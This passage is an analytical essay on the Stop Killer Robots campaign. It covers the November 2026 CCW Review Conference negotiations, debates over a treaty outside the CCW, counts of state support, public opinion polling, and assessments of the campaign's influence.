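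Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) set out the campaign's plan. Its first choice was a CCW mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. Failing that, it pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which offers a way round the veto. One state or a group of states sends a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all parties for their views. If a majority (currently 65) agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. The campaign did not explain how such a conference would adopt a text, so Article 8 may start negotiations without settling whether one state could still block the result. The campaign wrote that the route or forum was "less important than starting the process itself".

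The expert group's last session, which ended on 5 September, was a bad sign. All the parties agreed on a text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards possible treaty talks. But Russia and the United States had heavily weakened it, Løvold argues in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). In August, the campaign had asked states not to let anyone cut the text down.

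### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Delegates continued informally to get around the veto, but Russia had kept out observers such as the European Union. Stanciuc reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Most states wanted a legally binding agreement. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Midweek, the campaign published its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. News agencies reported similar numbers. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put support at around 100.

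Løvold, a critic of the outcome, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. The drafting took place behind closed doors, so the account relies partly on hallway talk, but the successive versions of the text also show much of what happened. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. Some states wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new document would mainly clarify or codify existing law.

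On Friday afternoon the screen in the meeting room showed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. During the night the majority gave way, and the framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and finally an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

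At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer committed states to a treaty, but Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. An hour later, negotiators announced a deal under which states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and a group of government experts would report back in 2028.

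Russia was the most persistent opponent, but two EU diplomats said that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France and Germany did not firmly support a treaty either. France wanted a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument". Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria did want binding rules, but a Brazilian diplomat said they softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Stanciuc takes these details from Politico.

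The decision did make some progress. The states had agreed to work on "possible measures" in 2021 and on "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and they have now agreed to work on an instrument. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said they would start drafting it over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But each change in wording took two or three years, and any state can still veto the instrument or stop it from being legally binding.

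The campaign's director, van Rooijen, said afterwards that armed forces were already deploying the technology and that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to act elsewhere. But two weeks after the conference, neither the campaign nor any state appears to have announced a separate process or an Article 8 proposal.

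In 2006, Norway had its alternative ready on the last day of the failed conference and began with 46 states. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had about twice as many states present, but no government was prepared to host the negotiations and risk a quarrel with allies over them. Austria has come closest, though in Geneva it was among the states that settled for the compromise.

### Would a treaty without the military powers be worth having?

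The obvious objection to negotiating outside the Convention is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Russia, the United States and Israel stay out, it would not bind some of the countries most likely to build and use these weapons. A weaker protocol that they accepted could protect people under attack better than a stronger treaty without them.

Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that a treaty could influence even states that never join, by setting international norms and stigmatising some technology and practices. Its 2022 report cites the treaty banning landmines, which China, Russia and the United States never joined. That treaty had still led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines and a large fall in new casualties. Many countries outside the cluster munitions treaty were also phasing those weapons out. More than half of the states with stockpiles of cluster munitions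 had taken part in negotiating that treaty, so a process outside the CCW can include countries that would have to give up weapons.

This is real evidence, although it comes from an organisation that campaigned for both treaties. The norm has since come under strain, with Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moving in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Stigma may also be harder to apply to autonomy. Anyone can find a mine after a war, but a drone that chose its own target may look just like one that a pilot steered, because the difference is in the software. However, the mine and cluster munition treaties also forbid members to help others with banned activities. A similar rule could apply to suppliers and allies in states that had joined, even if the main user had not.

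The opposing states say existing law is enough. In the 2023 First Committee debate, a delegate argued that the answer lies in "the faithful implementation of existing obligations", according to the UN General Assembly's record. In 2022 a group of six states led by the United States proposed principles and best practices for complying with the laws of war, and the United Kingdom suggested a manual. Russia, India and the United States have also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines do not panic, and Cuba replied that panic might be a good thing in a human being.

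The laws of war apply to these weapons, as the Assembly's resolutions affirm. A treaty that only restated them would add little, which is a fair objection to some of the wording under discussion in November. The objection is much weaker against the campaign's proposal to outlaw systems that target people, because that would be a new rule. A manual could not replace a treaty, since states would be free to ignore it.

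Russia also defends the CCW as the proper forum. In 2023 it told the First Committee that the Assembly's resolution "seeks to undermine what was created" under the convention, according to the United Nations (2023). The best argument for this view is that the CCW brings military powers and their critics together and weighs security needs alongside humanitarian ones. Some treaty supporters have also privately worried that a second process would look like bad faith. Human Rights Watch replies that the CCW parties' 2019 guiding principles call the convention "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others, and that outside talks need not stop the CCW's work. Russia's argument is also less persuasive because it blocked the agenda at the start of two rounds of CCW talks, in 2022 and 2026.

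## How effective has the campaign been?

The campaign has been much better at getting governments to discuss autonomous weapons than at getting them to restrict any. It helped put the subject before the CCW about a year after its launch, and it supplied the debate's main concept, meaningful human control. More than thirteen years after the launch, there is still no treaty, and armed forces use more autonomy than they did in 2013.

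### Getting on the agenda

The fullest outside assessment of the campaign's early years is in Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They concluded that the campaign "can certainly take credit" for the formal talks in Geneva and for the fact that governments had identified meaningful human control as a possible basis for regulation. They also doubted that anyone yet knew whether the public agreed with the campaign.

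People outside the campaign did some of the groundwork. Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur, called in 2010 for urgent attention to the legal and ethical problems of robotic weapons. His successor, Christof Heyns, presented a report on the subject to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, and France then took the issue to the CCW. But ICRAC, later one of the coalition's founders, had been raising the issue among experts since 2009. The campaign deserves more of the credit if its founders' earlier work is counted.

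The phrase "meaningful human control" is easier to trace, because Article 36, another founder of the campaign, introduced it. It probably spread partly because it is vague. Governments that can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is can still agree that people should stay in control, and leave the argument about "meaningful" for later. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement". The CCW's guiding principles of 2019 say that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, a weaker requirement than control over each attack. A strict standard might rule out some current practice, because a fighter pilot on a bombing mission often does not confirm the target by sight and relies on other people and systems to have found and checked it.

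### How many states support it?

About 30 states backed a ban between 2019 and 2021, and by 2024 campaigners could name more than 120 in favour of a treaty. These counts measure support for different things, so the increase does not by itself show a sudden breakthrough.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---:|---|
| October 2017 | 19 | A pre-emptive ban |
| November 2018 | 28 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
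| 2019–2021 | about 30 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| 2024 | more than 120 | A legally binding instrument |
| September 2026 | 76 | Moving towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument (count during the Review Conference) |

A government that wants to keep some autonomous weapons can't support a full ban, but it can support a legally binding instrument. Many governments already did. In November 2018, when only 28 states wanted a ban, most of the states at the CCW's meeting wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). Austria, Brazil and Chile had formally proposed one. In 2021 the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, called for a binding instrument. The campaign seems to have gained at least as much support by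 asking for something more governments could accept as by changing their minds. That is a reasonable strategy, but it makes the growth since 2021 look faster than it was.

Support has also broadened somewhat. In 2020 the states that wanted a ban were mostly in the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them. By November 2026 Belgium and Ireland were also arguing for binding rules. The campaign has not won over any of the leading military powers. China has come closest, signalling since 2018 that it might support a ban on using these weapons, though not on developing them.

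The written evidence is similar. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views in 2024, Automated Decision Research found that 47 of the 58 state submissions favoured some form of prohibition or regulation. These states were self-selected, however, and most UN members did not make a national submission. The 47 also include governments that agree on little else.

### What does the public think?

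The campaign commissioned its best-known poll from the market research company Ipsos in December 2018. Ipsos questioned between 500 and 1,000 people in each of 26 countries. It told them that the UN was reviewing weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent opposed it, 22 per cent did not, and 17 per cent were unsure. Majorities opposed it in 20 countries, including Russia (59 per cent), the United Kingdom (54) and the United States (52). Opposition was lowest in India, at 37 per cent. Two thirds of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half worried that the weapons would be unaccountable.

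An Ipsos poll in 28 countries in December 2020 again found more than three in five people opposed, as Solovyeva and Hynek note.

Human Rights Watch said in 2019 that public sentiment was "hardening", because an Ipsos poll in January 2017 had found only 56 per cent opposed. The earlier poll covered 23 countries and used slightly different wording. Opposition rose in 14 of the 23, in some by less than the margin of error. In less than two years it rose by 24 percentage points in China and fell by 10 in Russia. Swings that large suggest that many people had no settled opinion.

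In an experiment, Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, also found that support rose among American respondents who were told that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect US troops. People who heard no such arguments were mostly opposed. According to SIPRI, support also rose when respondents feared that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, summed up the result as "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual". He used a convenience sample, so the size of the effects may not hold for Americans in general.

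The dispute that followed was partly about law. Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision in the laws of war, the principles of humanity and the dictates of "public conscience" protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Campaigners argued that autonomous weapons offend that conscience, but Horowitz thought it too early to say so. The political scientist Carpenter (2016) disagreed in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, having found in a 2013 survey that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons. Carpenter compared Horowitz's scenarios to the ticking-time-bomb argument for torture, arguing that they focused people on short-term military need and left out civilian deaths, whereas conscience concerns what people believe is right.

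Carpenter's argument about conscience is stronger than Horowitz's. But a campaign also needs to know how voters will respond when a government at war tells them that these weapons save soldiers' lives, and Horowitz's experiment is more useful for that.

A larger survey suggests that the public opposes fully autonomous lethal force, but that this opposition does not extend far to other military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, conducted in January 2026. Respondents were asked about six military uses of AI, lethal and non-lethal, in which the software advised a human, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death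 decisions were less supportive of that use, but the objection had little to do with their views of the other five. The best predictor of support across all six was whether someone thought AI in general was beneficial. These results are encouraging for the treaty, but less so for the campaign's newer work on decision-support systems, which cannot count on the same instinctive dislike.

None of these surveys shows that the campaign persuaded anybody. Carpenter found that a majority already opposed the weapons in the year the campaign launched. Public opinion has also put little pressure on governments. Opposition in the 2018 poll was among the strongest in Turkey (78 per cent) and South Korea (74 per cent), yet both countries reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva in November 2026. Few people seem likely to vote on this issue.

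### Why is there no treaty?

The landmine campaign began in 1992 and had its treaty five years later. Critics say the killer robots campaign copied a method made for a different kind of weapon. Landmine campaigners had hospital data and photographs of people who had lost limbs. The campaign against blinding lasers could point to blindness, a single injury that everyone could imagine and feared. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that software can add to almost any weapon, and it leaves no typical wound. The campaign's early warning that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians may also become less persuasive as the technology improves.

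Around 2020, these critics recommended that the campaign talk more about human dignity, ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, and stay in the CCW and press for majority voting there. The campaign was already moving toward the first two and has since gone further. Its plan to use Article 8 of the convention resembles the third. These changes may have helped attract more states, but they did not change the positions of Russia or the United States, so the old strategy was probably not the main obstacle.

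Other critics say that campaigners spoke about law and ethics to governments that care mainly about security. These critics would have put more emphasis on arms races and the danger that automated forces could escalate a crisis before anyone could stop them. A military power might accept limits for those reasons even if it didn't care about human dignity. The criticism seems fair, although security arguments would not make a treaty easy to agree. Governments would want to check that rivals were complying, and nobody has a good way of inspecting the software in another country's weapons. The critics accept that a complete ban may not be achievable for now.

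Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the campaign's success in attracting allies hurt it. As more NGOs, experts and journalists joined in, they say, the public heard conflicting answers to basic questions, such as whether killer robots already exist and whether they have to use AI. Newspapers added pictures from *The Terminator*, even though campaigners asked them not to. Opponents could then dismiss the whole subject. In 2020 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, said that if killer robots meant "Skynet", the malevolent computer system in the *Terminator* films, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" China and Russia complained in Geneva about the lack of an agreed definition or real examples.

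Solovyeva and Hynek reached this view by searching campaign material, press coverage and state papers for examples. Such examples can show that the messages were inconsistent, but not that a clearer message would have produced a treaty. A government that doesn't want to give up a weapon will usually find fault with the definition. The name may also matter less than they suggest. In an early American survey, 500 people were asked about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots", and the results were almost the same. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest an expert debate aimed at the lowest common denominator, but much of what happened in Geneva in November 2026 already fit that description, and Russia resisted even that.

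The history of blinding lasers suggests a simpler explanation, which is that armed forces have much more to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 after much less campaigning than there has been against autonomous weapons. The lasers had little military value, and the United States came to support the ban. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link.

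Defenders of the campaign can also point to bad luck. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared*, written after the failed Review Conference of 2021, noted that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had each left the CCW after one failed conference, while this one had stayed through two, and gave the pandemic as one reason for the delay. Russia invaded Ukraine soon afterwards, and no message was likely to persuade it to give up a promising weapon during a war. Other disarmament campaigns are struggling as well. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, published by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in May 2026, offered campaigners advice on messages, partnerships and tactics for "challenging times".

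The diplomacy has made some progress since around 2021, when it was reasonable to call it stalled. The General Assembly has since passed several resolutions by large majorities, and the CCW's experts have agreed on a text.

### Did diplomats adopt "digital dehumanisation"?

There is little sign that governments have adopted the campaign's new term. States that object to machines killing people have mostly used older words, such as "dignity" and "ethics". UN Secretary-General António Guterres called these weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" in 2018, before the campaign began using the term.

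The policy that goes with the phrase, a ban on systems that target people, has done better. Caribbean states adopted it in their 2023 declaration. But the Red Cross had asked for the same ban two years earlier, and cautious foreign ministries may well have found it easier to follow the Red Cross than a campaign.

The demand made less progress in Geneva, where the campaign complained in March 2025 that the rolling text did not prohibit systems that target people. The omission was a serious setback because this ban is the part of the campaign's proposal that depends most on its argument about dehumanisation, whereas a rule on human control could be justified by safety and existing law alone.

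### Has it changed what armed forces do?

The campaign has least to show for its influence on armed forces. SIPRI found in 2017 that campaigning had made autonomous weapons politically sensitive for them, but it listed many other obstacles to adoption. Commanders distrusted technology that might fail at a crucial moment, budgets were tight, and the laws of war already limited where such weapons could operate. Pride was another obstacle. In a survey of US Air Force pilots, a third said they would rather leave the service than fly a remotely piloted aircraft. The campaign can hardly take credit for the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in November 2012, five months before the campaign's public launch.

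SIPRI expected armed forces to adopt autonomy slowly unless a major war broke out between modern militaries. Such a war has since broken out in Ukraine, and Jungherr and colleagues note that autonomous drones and ground robots have become an important part of the country's defence. The United States also reportedly used AI to help select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. Stop Killer Robots itself wrote in its latest annual report that states and companies were able to develop, test and deploy these technologies "with minimal constraint".

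The campaign's prospects with companies once looked better. In June 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI for use in weapons, and Human Rights Watch cited this as an example for others to follow. Google dropped the promise in 2025.

There is no good reason to assume that the campaign has had more influence than anyone can document, though it may have. Some government may have quietly decided against a weapon because it expected an outcry, and such decisions seldom leave a public record.

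### How much is due to the campaign?

Several powerful organisations and governments have wanted roughly the same thing as the campaign. The Red Cross has urged states to set limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. Guterres has called for a prohibition, and Austria has pressed for negotiations since 2018. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the 2015 open letter signed by 3,105 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people. The institute was not part of the coalition at the time, but SIPRI mentioned the letter as evidence of the campaign's success in mobilising experts.

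The campaign deserves some credit for this support, because its founders planned from the start to recruit such allies. But the allies also had their own reasons, and the Red Cross had been trying to restrict inhumane weapons long before the campaign existed. Nobody can say how many of the states that now want a treaty would have wanted one without the campaign.

A narrower question, whether the campaign's small grants changed governments' positions, might be answerable by comparing countries covered by the grants with similar countries that received no money. The comparison would be imperfect, because the campaign presumably sends grants where it expects them to help, but it would be better evidence than a list of events and signatures. None of the campaign's main funders appears to have published anything like it.
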